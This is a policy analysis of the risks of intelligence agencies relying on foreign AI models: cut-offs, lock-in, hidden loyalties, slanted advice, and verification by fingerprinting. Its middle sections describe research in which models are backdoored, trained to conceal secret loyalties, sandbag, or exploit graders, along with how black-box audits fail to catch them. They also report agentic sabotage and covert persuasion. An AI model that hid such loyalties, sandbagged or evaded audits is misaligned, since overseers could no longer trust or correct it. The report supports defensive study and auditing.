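Running its own copy of a foreign company's weights gives a buyer the best protection against a cut-off for the least loss of quality, if the company agrees. Many companies will not hand over their most valuable asset. The law may also restrict a copy that still runs. The June order covered re-export and transfer as well as export, so a similar order might forbid a buyer to move a copy between its own sites. The supplier can still cut the buyer off if the software needs a key that the supplier renews every month.

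An agency that hosts a model itself can still face disputes over how it uses the model. Claude ran in the Pentagon's classified cloud, but the contract limited what the Pentagon could do with it.

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems, because no one can recall copies users have already downloaded. But many of the strongest ones are Chinese, and tests have found official Chinese framing in several of them, even after other companies had retrained them. This may not matter much for some tasks, such as sorting files by language or finding duplicates. An agency could use such a model for those tasks and not for questions about Taiwan.

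Using several suppliers is the cheapest way to guard against one company's decisions, and it lets analysts compare answers. It gives less protection when the suppliers' government restricts access. On the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the June order, OpenAI, at the US government's request, released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. A buyer that had kept OpenAI in reserve would have found that its second American supplier was also limiting access. The reserve has to include at least one model that can be supplied without US government permission.

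A second supplier also helps only if the agency can switch to it in practice. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, began using software from the American data-analysis company Palantir in 2016, after the 2015 Paris attacks, because it had no French product ready. French officials wanted a domestic replacement, but in December 2025 Palantir announced that the DGSI had renewed its contract for three more years. Palantir did not need to threaten anyone to keep the contract, because analysts learn a tool, the service organises its data around it, and switching becomes more expensive each year.

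The same could happen with AI even if the model is easy to replace, because an agency may build its search tools, prompts and security approvals around one company's product. Greenberg Traurig warned customers in June to check whether their software called the suspended models without their knowledge. An agency could check for such dependence by switching off its main model for a day each month and recording what stops working.

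### The case against full self-sufficiency

Building a national model probably isn't a complete answer for most countries. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* notes that the necessary chips, computing power, talent and capital are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Britain's Sovereign AI programme has £500 million to support domestic companies, whereas investors valued Anthropic alone at more than $900 billion. A budget and a company valuation are not directly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of the scale. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that even India can achieve the sovereignty its leaders want, and argues that such countries need assured access to foreign AI.

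A national model would also shift a government's dependence to other suppliers rather than end it. A government that trains its own model on American-designed chips can lose the next shipment to an export order. It would still have the chips it owns, but it may fall further behind each year. A domestic supplier is not necessarily trustworthy either. A Swiss company sold insecure encryption devices to Switzerland's own federal administration.

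Avoiding foreign models may do the most harm by weakening analysis on ordinary days. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency can process 1,000 reports a day with a foreign model but only 700 with a national or open-weight one. If it uses the foreign model and falls back on the weaker one during a 19-day outage, about as long as Fable was unavailable, it processes 5,700 fewer reports. If it uses the weaker model all year, it processes 109,500 fewer. The comparison changes if the outage comes in the week of an invasion or if the foreign model's summaries are slanted. But if a fallback is ready, a short outage alone is a poor reason to accept a much worse model permanently.

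Self-sufficiency could also damage cooperation. If every ally built its own model and stopped sharing test results, each would have to find the same faults alone. Smaller states could instead share the cost of a model, but they would then depend on one another. According to eWeek, the British committee wanted ministers to decide where Britain must own a capability, where it can work with partners and where buying access is enough.

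An intelligence agency has the strongest case for owning the models it uses for work it could not postpone in a crisis, such as translating urgent intercepts and comparing them with earlier reports. A modest model on the agency's own computers may be good enough for this work, especially if the agency keeps linguists who can check the output. It could still buy the best foreign models for tasks such as searching public sources or suggesting hypotheses, where its analysts can compare the output with other evidence and could manage without the models for a few weeks.

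## Experiments with models given a hidden loyalty

A government that runs a foreign model on its own computers cannot easily lose access to it suddenly, but the model keeps whatever the supplier trained into it. The most worrying possibility is a *hidden loyalty*, where a model has been trained to favour one person, company or state and does not disclose this. Nobody has publicly caught an AI supplier selling such a model, so researchers have no equivalent of the Crypto AG histories to study. They have instead altered models themselves, given them to auditors who did not know what the change was, and counted how often the auditors found it.

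### From open bias to hidden loyalty

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report aimed at the US government, describes three ways of turning a model against its users. From least to most sophisticated, they are general biases, *backdoors* (behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met), and loyalties.

| Type | When it appears | Possible effect in an intelligence agency | Banerjee and Aarne's view |
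|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic ideological bias | Whenever the subject comes up | Summaries that repeat a government's account of its own conduct | The least worrying, because it is fairly easy to detect |
| Basic backdoor | Only when the model meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a sign that it is inside a government system | Normal work in tests, insecure code for one ministry | Already feasible, and harder to detect |
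| Sophisticated secret loyalty | Across many situations, with no fixed trigger | Slanted assessments on whatever matters most to the favoured state, and good behaviour under test | The most severe in the long term, but beyond the models of the time |

Banerjee and Aarne think bias is easy to detect because it is consistent, so evaluators can find it by asking about politically sensitive subjects repeatedly. The tests of DeepSeek and Kimi broadly support this, although some of the slant appeared only in one language or after a small change of wording. Banerjee and Aarne accept that finding a bias is easier than correcting it. People disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and developers struggle to remove a subtle bias without making the model worse at other things.

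Repeated questions are much less useful for detecting a backdoor. If a tester asks ten thousand questions and none contains the trigger, every answer will look normal.

A sophisticated loyalty would require much more of the model, which would have to recognise its situation, work out what would help the favoured state, and adapt to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the "situational awareness, intelligence, and agency" for this, but that models might acquire them in the near future.

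That judgement already looks too reassuring. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models, the most capable ones available, sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as autonomous agents in test scenarios. Such sabotage takes many of the same abilities as secretly serving a foreign state. But no one has yet publicly demonstrated a frontier model that pursues an outsider's interests across many unrelated tasks and passes its developer's checks. Such a loyalty is probably now better described as undemonstrated than as beyond the models' ability.

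Banerjee and Aarne add that a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is. The same tampering that produces a crude bias today could produce something much subtler in a more capable successor.

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned that foreign intelligence services will tamper with American models, but they also include company executives among the possible culprits, since senior people can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. A foreign buyer also has to consider the risk of tampering by the supplier.

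### Fifty-six altered models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of whether auditors can find such changes. It uses copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, each given one of 14 behaviours. Some were conspicuous, such as always flattering the user. Others, such as scepticism about AI regulation and a "subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions", appeared only on certain subjects.

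The researchers trained each behaviour into four copies of the model, for a total of 56. The four copies differed in how they were trained to have the behaviour and how they were trained not to admit to it.

The auditor was also an AI, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each altered model at length and then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if another AI judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues audited every model 16 times with every set of tools. Human auditors could not have done this, because they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

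The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and was most reliable on conspicuous behaviours such as flattery. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI write many fragments of text, which the altered model then continued as if completing a document. Training a model to guard its answers in conversation may have less effect when the model is only continuing a text.

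Sheshadri and colleagues class this as a *black-box* tool because the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. But the auditor must bypass the usual chat format, which many commercial services do not allow. The researchers liken the ordinary conversation in their test to what most suppliers offer, so 35.5% is probably the more relevant figure for an agency using a hosted model.

Neither average describes any particular model very well, and an agency would not know which kind of altered model it had bought. On one kind, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the investigator less successful.

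Extra tools could do harm by producing false leads. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, often led them to claim faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The investigator also misinterpreted accurate summaries of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, mistaking the behaviour for flattery. Some of the failures were therefore due to the investigator, and a stronger model or an experienced person might have avoided them.

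However, the scoring was generous. A minister would learn little from an agency that gave him ten theories about a foreign model, at most one of them right. And because all 56 models had something to find, the test did not measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a model that had none.

A much smaller experiment did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained those three models to conceal anything, and five models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

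### The preference for Russia

The preference for Russia is the AuditBench behaviour closest to an intelligence agency's concern. AuditBench labels it "Secret Loyalty", but it is nearer to a bias on Banerjee and Aarne's scale, because it needed no trigger beyond a discussion of policy and the researchers did not train the model to plan on Russia's behalf.

The hidden loyalty was still hard to find. In a post introducing the study, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary questioning often failed to bring out, which left the investigator with nothing to identify. It was also one of six behaviours they used to develop their tools, so the tools may have done better on it than they would on a loyalty the researchers had never seen.

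This seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne's claim that bias is easy to detect, but they were probably thinking of evaluators who already know which subjects to ask about. The AuditBench investigator began without knowing whether it was looking for flattery, invented citations or sympathy for a foreign country. An agency could narrow the search by asking about the same policy with different countries' names attached, as Chupilkin did, and would then have a good chance of detecting a preference for Russia.

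An agency could suspect the wrong country. AuditBench's model was built on an American company's weights but favoured Russia, so a buyer who tested only for American slant might have missed it. An outsider who tampers with a supplier's model, or a company that adapts and resells it, may have different loyalties from the supplier.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a loyalty confined to narrow circumstances, even when they knew whom it favoured.

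### What auditors gain from seeing inside

Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests inadequate for national security and are more hopeful about *white-box* tests, in which the auditor can also inspect the model's weights or internal activity. An earlier experiment with human auditors supports their view. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high marks from an automated grader by exploiting the grader's known errors. They then asked four teams, who did not know how the model had been trained, to find out what was wrong with it.

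Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. This is weak evidence that the extra access made the difference, because the fourth team might have failed even with it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator that could also analyse data and look inside the model, and it succeeded 42% of the time.

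In AuditBench, by contrast, white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised average success only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model to audit, and slightly reduced it on models with stronger training against disclosure. The two results may differ because access to the training data made much of the difference in 2025, and AuditBench's investigator did not have that access. The investigator was also a small AI model, which may make poorer use of complicated internal measurements than a team of researchers.

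This explanation is awkward for a government, because downloading an open-weight model gives it the weights but usually not the training data. It would have more to work with than the losing team had, but would lack the data that all the winning teams could use.

A newer white-box method uses a small add-on that is meant to make an altered model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) created hundreds of altered copies of Llama with known behaviours and used them to train the add-on. On AuditBench, an investigator with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, and the add-on produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models.

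Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next best tool. They apparently took that figure from an earlier version of AuditBench, before its makers corrected a fault in some of the models and reran their experiments. The best tool in the new AuditBench results scores 58.0%, so the new method's lead may be small or absent.

The add-on was also better at revealing individual behaviours than their underlying cause. When researchers applied it to a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 game, it revealed 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with 2 when they questioned the model without it. But it never revealed the central fact that the model was trying to please its grader. An agency might similarly learn that a model softens its assessments of one country's exports, elections and army without learning that a single aim connects these assessments.

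In most auditing research, someone adds a behaviour to an ordinary model, so the auditor is looking for a difference from the original. But a foreign supplier controls the original too. In one of their smaller experiments, Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that were already in the model before they began building the add-on. Correct descriptions fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%, which was still better than direct questioning, which had produced none. The drop suggests that a buyer without a clean copy for comparison has a considerably harder task.

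Deliberate underperformance, which would let a model refuse a task silently, is another problem for auditors. In a 2025 auditing game run by Britain's AI Security Institute, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify which models were holding back. Shenoy and colleagues report that their add-on mentioned such behaviour in 33.0% of answers from two of those models, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that were not holding back. An auditor could treat the higher rate as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof.

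American intelligence agencies have been working on part of this problem since 2019, when their research arm, IARPA, started TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors. It began with image classifiers and later covered language models. The US standards institute, NIST, gave research teams large batches of models, typically with backdoors in about half, and tested their detectors on batches the teams had not seen. Some detectors looked for traces of tampering in the weights, while others searched for an input that would trigger the backdoor.

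NIST told the teams which of the practice models contained backdoors, so they could train detectors to recognize tampering in that type of model. A government that buys one foreign model has no such labeled examples and would have to make its own by altering copies of similar models.

TrojAI also found "natural" backdoors, which are odd inputs that make an untampered model misbehave much as a planted trigger would. Finding a trigger therefore does not show that somebody planted it. The Swiss army's signals office had the same difficulty with the suspect Crypto AG machine.

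### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no feasible number of test queries will reveal, provided that secure digital signatures exist. That assumption still holds. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December do not affect the newer American standards, which include digital signatures. A separate theoretical attack on those standards is far from practical, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

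The theorem implies that a supplier cannot prove that its model has no backdoor merely by letting customers ask it as many questions as they like. It does not show that any supplier has planted a backdoor, or that every backdoor is undetectable.

### From altered models to a state's product

AuditBench shows that a model can favour a foreign state on some subjects while rarely admitting it when questioned and often not revealing it in ordinary conversation. It cannot show how many suppliers have built such a model, because the researchers planted every behaviour themselves.

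It is also unclear whether a real loyalty would be easier or harder to find than the experimental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief additional training tends to change a small and readable part of a model, so the behaviours they trained in may be easier to detect than ones that develop more diffusely. A state would also have more time and money than the researchers had, and could try the published auditing tools on its product before selling it. Crypto AG's owners similarly required that the flaws in its products go undetected by the usual statistical tests.

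An agency could also put in more effort than AuditBench's investigator, which had to stop after writing about 25,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report. The agency could spend months on one model with help from a much stronger AI, and it could use its own old cases to test the model. A loyalty helps the state behind it only if it changes some assessments, and if it changes many, the agency may notice the errors. A loyalty that affected a single decision every few years would be far harder to catch this way.

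The effect of model size is also uncertain. The best commercial models are far more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, which could make a loyalty in them subtler. But when Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the largest described its planted behaviours correctly 77.3% of the time and the smallest only 37.7%. All three were small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the larger models that governments most want to buy.

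The researchers in these experiments also knew what preferences they had put in the models, so AuditBench's investigator succeeded as soon as it guessed that a model favoured Russia. An agency that found the same preference would still have to determine whether anyone had intended it, as with DeepSeek's answer about Bucha.

Even a model's developers may not know every behavior they have trained into it. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 records of their own audits and found that some of the altered models sometimes ended an answer with an invented reply from the user. This unintended behavior appeared in about a fifth of the records. The researchers traced it to a mistake in their training data, and an outside auditor might not have had access to that data.

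## Whether people notice slanted advice from AI

If an audit misses a slant in a foreign model, the analysts who read its output might still catch it, but experiments offer only weak support for this. People who received slanted advice from an AI usually moved towards it, and many did not notice the slant. Most participants were members of the public, however, and no published experiment seems to have given intelligence analysts slanted AI summaries and counted how many noticed the slant. The closest evidence comes from studies of army cadets identifying aircraft and analysts looking for fake photographs.

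### The early experiments

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. A hidden instruction made the assistant favour social media for some participants and criticise it for others.

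People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains part of this, since the assistant had more effect on people who finished quickly. But it also affected those who took four to six minutes, which was plenty of time to write five sentences. The writers' opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

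Only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with their own view, compared with 30% when it disagreed. This is discouraging for intelligence work, where the most damaging errors often fit what analysts already believe, as Curveball's story did.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to discuss politics with a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or, for comparison, neutral. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it.

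Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different aspects of the subject, so the conservative one talked more about security. A reader who checked only for false statements would have missed this framing.

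Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, but they had moved about as far towards its position as the people who saw no bias. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing the bias, and some participants may have become suspicious only when the researchers asked. Still, an analyst who suspects a slant won't necessarily know how far to correct for it.

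### Trust in an AI adviser

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in a national security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

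Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. They followed a human adviser slightly more than an AI when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more when the adviser was described as still in testing. People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often, after 25% of its recommendations, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. An agency that has just given all its staff an AI assistant and a short course may therefore have many people at the stage where they trust AI most.

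The experiment did not measure whether anyone suspected the AI, and the AI's errors were random. A slanted model would err in one direction, which might be easier to notice over many cases but would do more harm before anyone noticed.

### Covert persuasion by newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now very old models. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger test with five much better models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to promote, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot.

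The detection score in the table is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted, or zero if they noticed nothing.

| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
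| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. This gives users some protection, because a supplier that wants to stay unnoticed has to push less hard. The chatbot that hid its aim still got 14 more people in every hundred to choose a promoted book than the neutral chatbot. The five models did not differ significantly.

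Only 14.6% of participants who used a chatbot that concealed its bias reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. An agency might therefore gain more from prompting analysts to look for a slant than from teaching them to describe one.

People would presumably take more care over a warning of war than over choosing a free book. But the participants knew their own tastes, whereas an analyst often relies on a summary because she doesn't yet know what the reports contain.

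### Cadets and intelligence analysts

Some evidence suggests that professional training reduces automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%.

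Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when it was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Even the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve when the correct answer was visible. The researchers also count both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust because it seems to include people who had already chosen the right answer and kept it.

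Training may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but a foreign buyer often has only the supplier's word that it is.

The experiment tested only wrong advice, not whether people notice when an AI leaves something out. Research on aviation and other monitoring tasks has found that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In intelligence summaries, omissions are probably more dangerous than wrong advice, because they give the analyst no statement to question.

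One recent experiment tested working analysts, though on images rather than advice. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US government analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Before any training, the analysts were right 72% of the time. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger set the images came from, so being an analyst gave no obvious advantage.

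A 30-minute lesson raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points, although the sample was small and the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. They improved mainly because they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. This is encouraging, because earlier courses had often just made people more suspicious of everything. But the instructor could point to visible flaws such as malformed hands and impossible shadows, whereas a slanted summary has no such flaws and may contain only accurate sentences.

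### Warnings

In the book experiment, a warning and labels doubled the detection score but did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose promoted books. In a political experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic view that most economists reject. The published version reports that people who first read a warning that the model was politically biased did change their minds less than those who read no warning. A vaguer notice, which mentioned bias without giving its direction, had less effect.

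The two results may differ because people had more reason to resist a political opponent than a bookseller. The political result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful, so the warning made people less willing to accept a correction that most economists would endorse. Warning analysts about a foreign model might likewise lead them to discount its accurate summaries. The agency would also need to know which way the model leaned, which may not be towards the supplier's country.

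Too much distrust of automated systems can be fatal. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

### Reasons, sources and a prior view

A slanted model can give true and relevant reasons for a slanted conclusion, so asking it to explain itself may not expose the slant. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that overly simple or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users check the output themselves worked better.

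Links to sources make it easier to check an AI's answers, but do not ensure that anyone does. *When the source is a bot* compared how people judged answers from Google and from Microsoft's Bing-Chat. All the participants used some critical method, but some also trusted a Bing-Chat answer because a machine had produced it. Sixteen showed confirmation bias with both tools, looking for material that supported what they already thought.

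Links also show only the sources the model used. In the invented case of the two armoured brigades, an analyst could follow every link in the summary and still miss the medical officer's intercept if the model had left it out. She would be more likely to find it if the software listed all forty reports and marked the ones the summary had not used.

Another proposal is for analysts to write down their own view before reading the AI's. Participants did this in both aircraft experiments and in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the latter, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that had learned from slightly biased human judgements and amplified their bias. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. Recording a view first therefore doesn't prevent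 the AI from influencing people. It may reduce the influence, but these experiments cannot show by how much because no participants saw the AI's answer first.

Recording analysts' first views also lets the agency see later how often the model changed their minds and in which direction. If the model mostly lowered estimates of the threat from one country, someone could ask why.

### Structured analytic techniques

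Intelligence agencies already teach methods meant to counter bias. The best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations and marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one. She then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

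The method has done poorly in trials. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned it with analysts who used no particular method, 50 in all. The analysts estimated how likely a person was to belong to each of four invented tribes, a task for which the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final estimates were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts did not follow all the steps and that the evidence on confirmation bias was mixed.

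An artificial puzzle with exact probabilities may be an unfair test of a method designed for messy cases. The grid could still help a team see where its members disagree. But it would offer little protection against a slanted AI, because it contains only the hypotheses and evidence that reach the analyst. If the AI had suggested the hypotheses and chosen the evidence, the analyst could fill in the grid perfectly and still reach the supplier's preferred conclusion.

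A statistical method did much better in the 2018 trial. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If the same summary lowers every analyst's estimated probability of an attack by 15 percentage points, their average will also fall by 15 points.

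### Teams under review

Unlike the people in most of these experiments, intelligence analysts know their subject and have to defend their conclusions to colleagues, and a reviewer may ask them for the source of any sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the software and whether users are accountable for the result. This suggests that a good team would catch a crude slant more often than a member of the public choosing a book would.

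A team is much less certain to catch a subtle slant in an AI summary than an obvious one. A reviewer who reads only the same summary as the author has no independent view of the evidence. American agencies had experienced analysts and several layers of review in 2002 but accepted Curveball's reports, partly because so many people began from the same assumption. Time pressure would make a slant harder to catch, since few reviewers can reread forty reports to check one paragraph.

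A model's good record could also make a team less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a foreign model had summarised reports well for a year, analysts might be checking its work least closely when its supplier began to slant it.

None of these experiments tested a whole team over months. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based experiments as a next step. An intelligence agency could run one privately by slanting some summaries of old cases and seeing whether the finished assessments changed.

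### What happens to analysts' own skill

Analysts can catch a model's mistakes only if they can still do the work themselves. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns that policymakers who use AI to gather information, analyse it and draft documents may lose those skills, individually and as institutions. The paper, a policy brief with no measurements of its own, advises governments to keep the capacity to work without a model.

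The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find bowel growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Judging a government's intentions is also a broader skill than spotting growths on a screen, and it may fade more slowly or be harder to measure.

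People can also pick up a model's bias and keep it when they work without the model. In the face experiment, using the biased AI made people's own judgements more biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which participants classified images of tissue samples as healthy or diseased. Most participants classified 60 images with help from a biased AI, then 25 without it. Warning people beforehand that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they carried over.

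If analysts learn in the same way, they could keep a model's slant even after their agency replaced the model. Junior analysts would be most at risk, because they might never have learned to judge the subject without the model. An agency could check for this by having analysts work through some closed cases unaided every few months and comparing their results with a baseline, which it would need to collect before signing the contract for the model.

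## What verification would need

Analysts may not notice a slant in a foreign model's work, so their agency has to check the model itself. It needs to establish six things:

- Its analysts are using the model it tested.
- The model's answers carry no slant larger than the agency can accept.
- The model has no hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.
- The agency knows how the supplier trained it.
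- A reviewer can trace each assessment back to raw reporting.
- The agency can keep working if it loses the model.

Some of these checks need nothing from the supplier, while others need access that most suppliers refuse.

### Whether analysts are using the model the agency tested

Checking that the model in use is the one the agency tested is easiest when the agency holds the weights. A *file fingerprint*, or hash, is a short code calculated from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight produces a different code. The agency calculates the fingerprint of the model it tests and stores it where nobody who runs the system can alter it. Each time a machine loads the model, it recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

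A matching fingerprint doesn't prove the weights are trustworthy. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that such checks only compare a file with what its source published, so they miss any tampering before publication. If a supplier trained a slant into the model, the fingerprint would still match.

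The agency must also fingerprint the software around the model, because filters and standing instructions can change the answers even when the weights stay the same. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable's filters pass requests on subjects such as cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI may also send developers' requests to GPT-5.2 if they look like hacking, according to its *Cyber Safety* page.

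For a day or two in June 2026, users were not told when one of Fable's filters weakened its answers to requests about building the most advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves Anthropic's original wording about the filter, which the company has since replaced. Anthropic expected the filter to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it apologised and made the limits visible after researchers protested (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). This was a deliberate silent refusal by a supplier, although Anthropic had disclosed it, and critics learned of it from a paragraph in a 319-page document.

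With a hosted model, the buyer has no file to fingerprint and may know little more than the model's name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, all under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether more precise labels help. Over two months they repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names, four of which included a date that supposedly fixed the version. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code identifying the system that had produced it. Across 69,600 answers, the number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223.

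A change of hardware or serving software might be enough to alter the code, so OpenAI did not necessarily change the weights hundreds of times. OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers, and a customer who sees a new code cannot tell a harmless change from an important one. OpenAI is also phasing the code out, and its newer interface does not provide it.

### Recognising a hosted model from its answers

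A buyer can try to identify a hosted model by its habits. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a colour or a random number from 1 to 100. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and they tend to fail in different ways. When asked for a number in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. A buyer can use the method as follows:

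1. Ask a trusted copy of the model the questions many times and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Ask the hosted service the same questions, mixed in with ordinary work.
3. Measure how far the two sets of answers differ, and investigate if the difference exceeds a limit set in advance.

An audit of 240 questions costs a few cents at most. At that size, the test wrongly rejected about 9.5% of genuine models and wrongly accepted about 9.5% of impostors. A buyer who ran it every week would get about five false alarms a year from an honest supplier. Using all of Bruckner's questions reduced both error rates to 7.3%.

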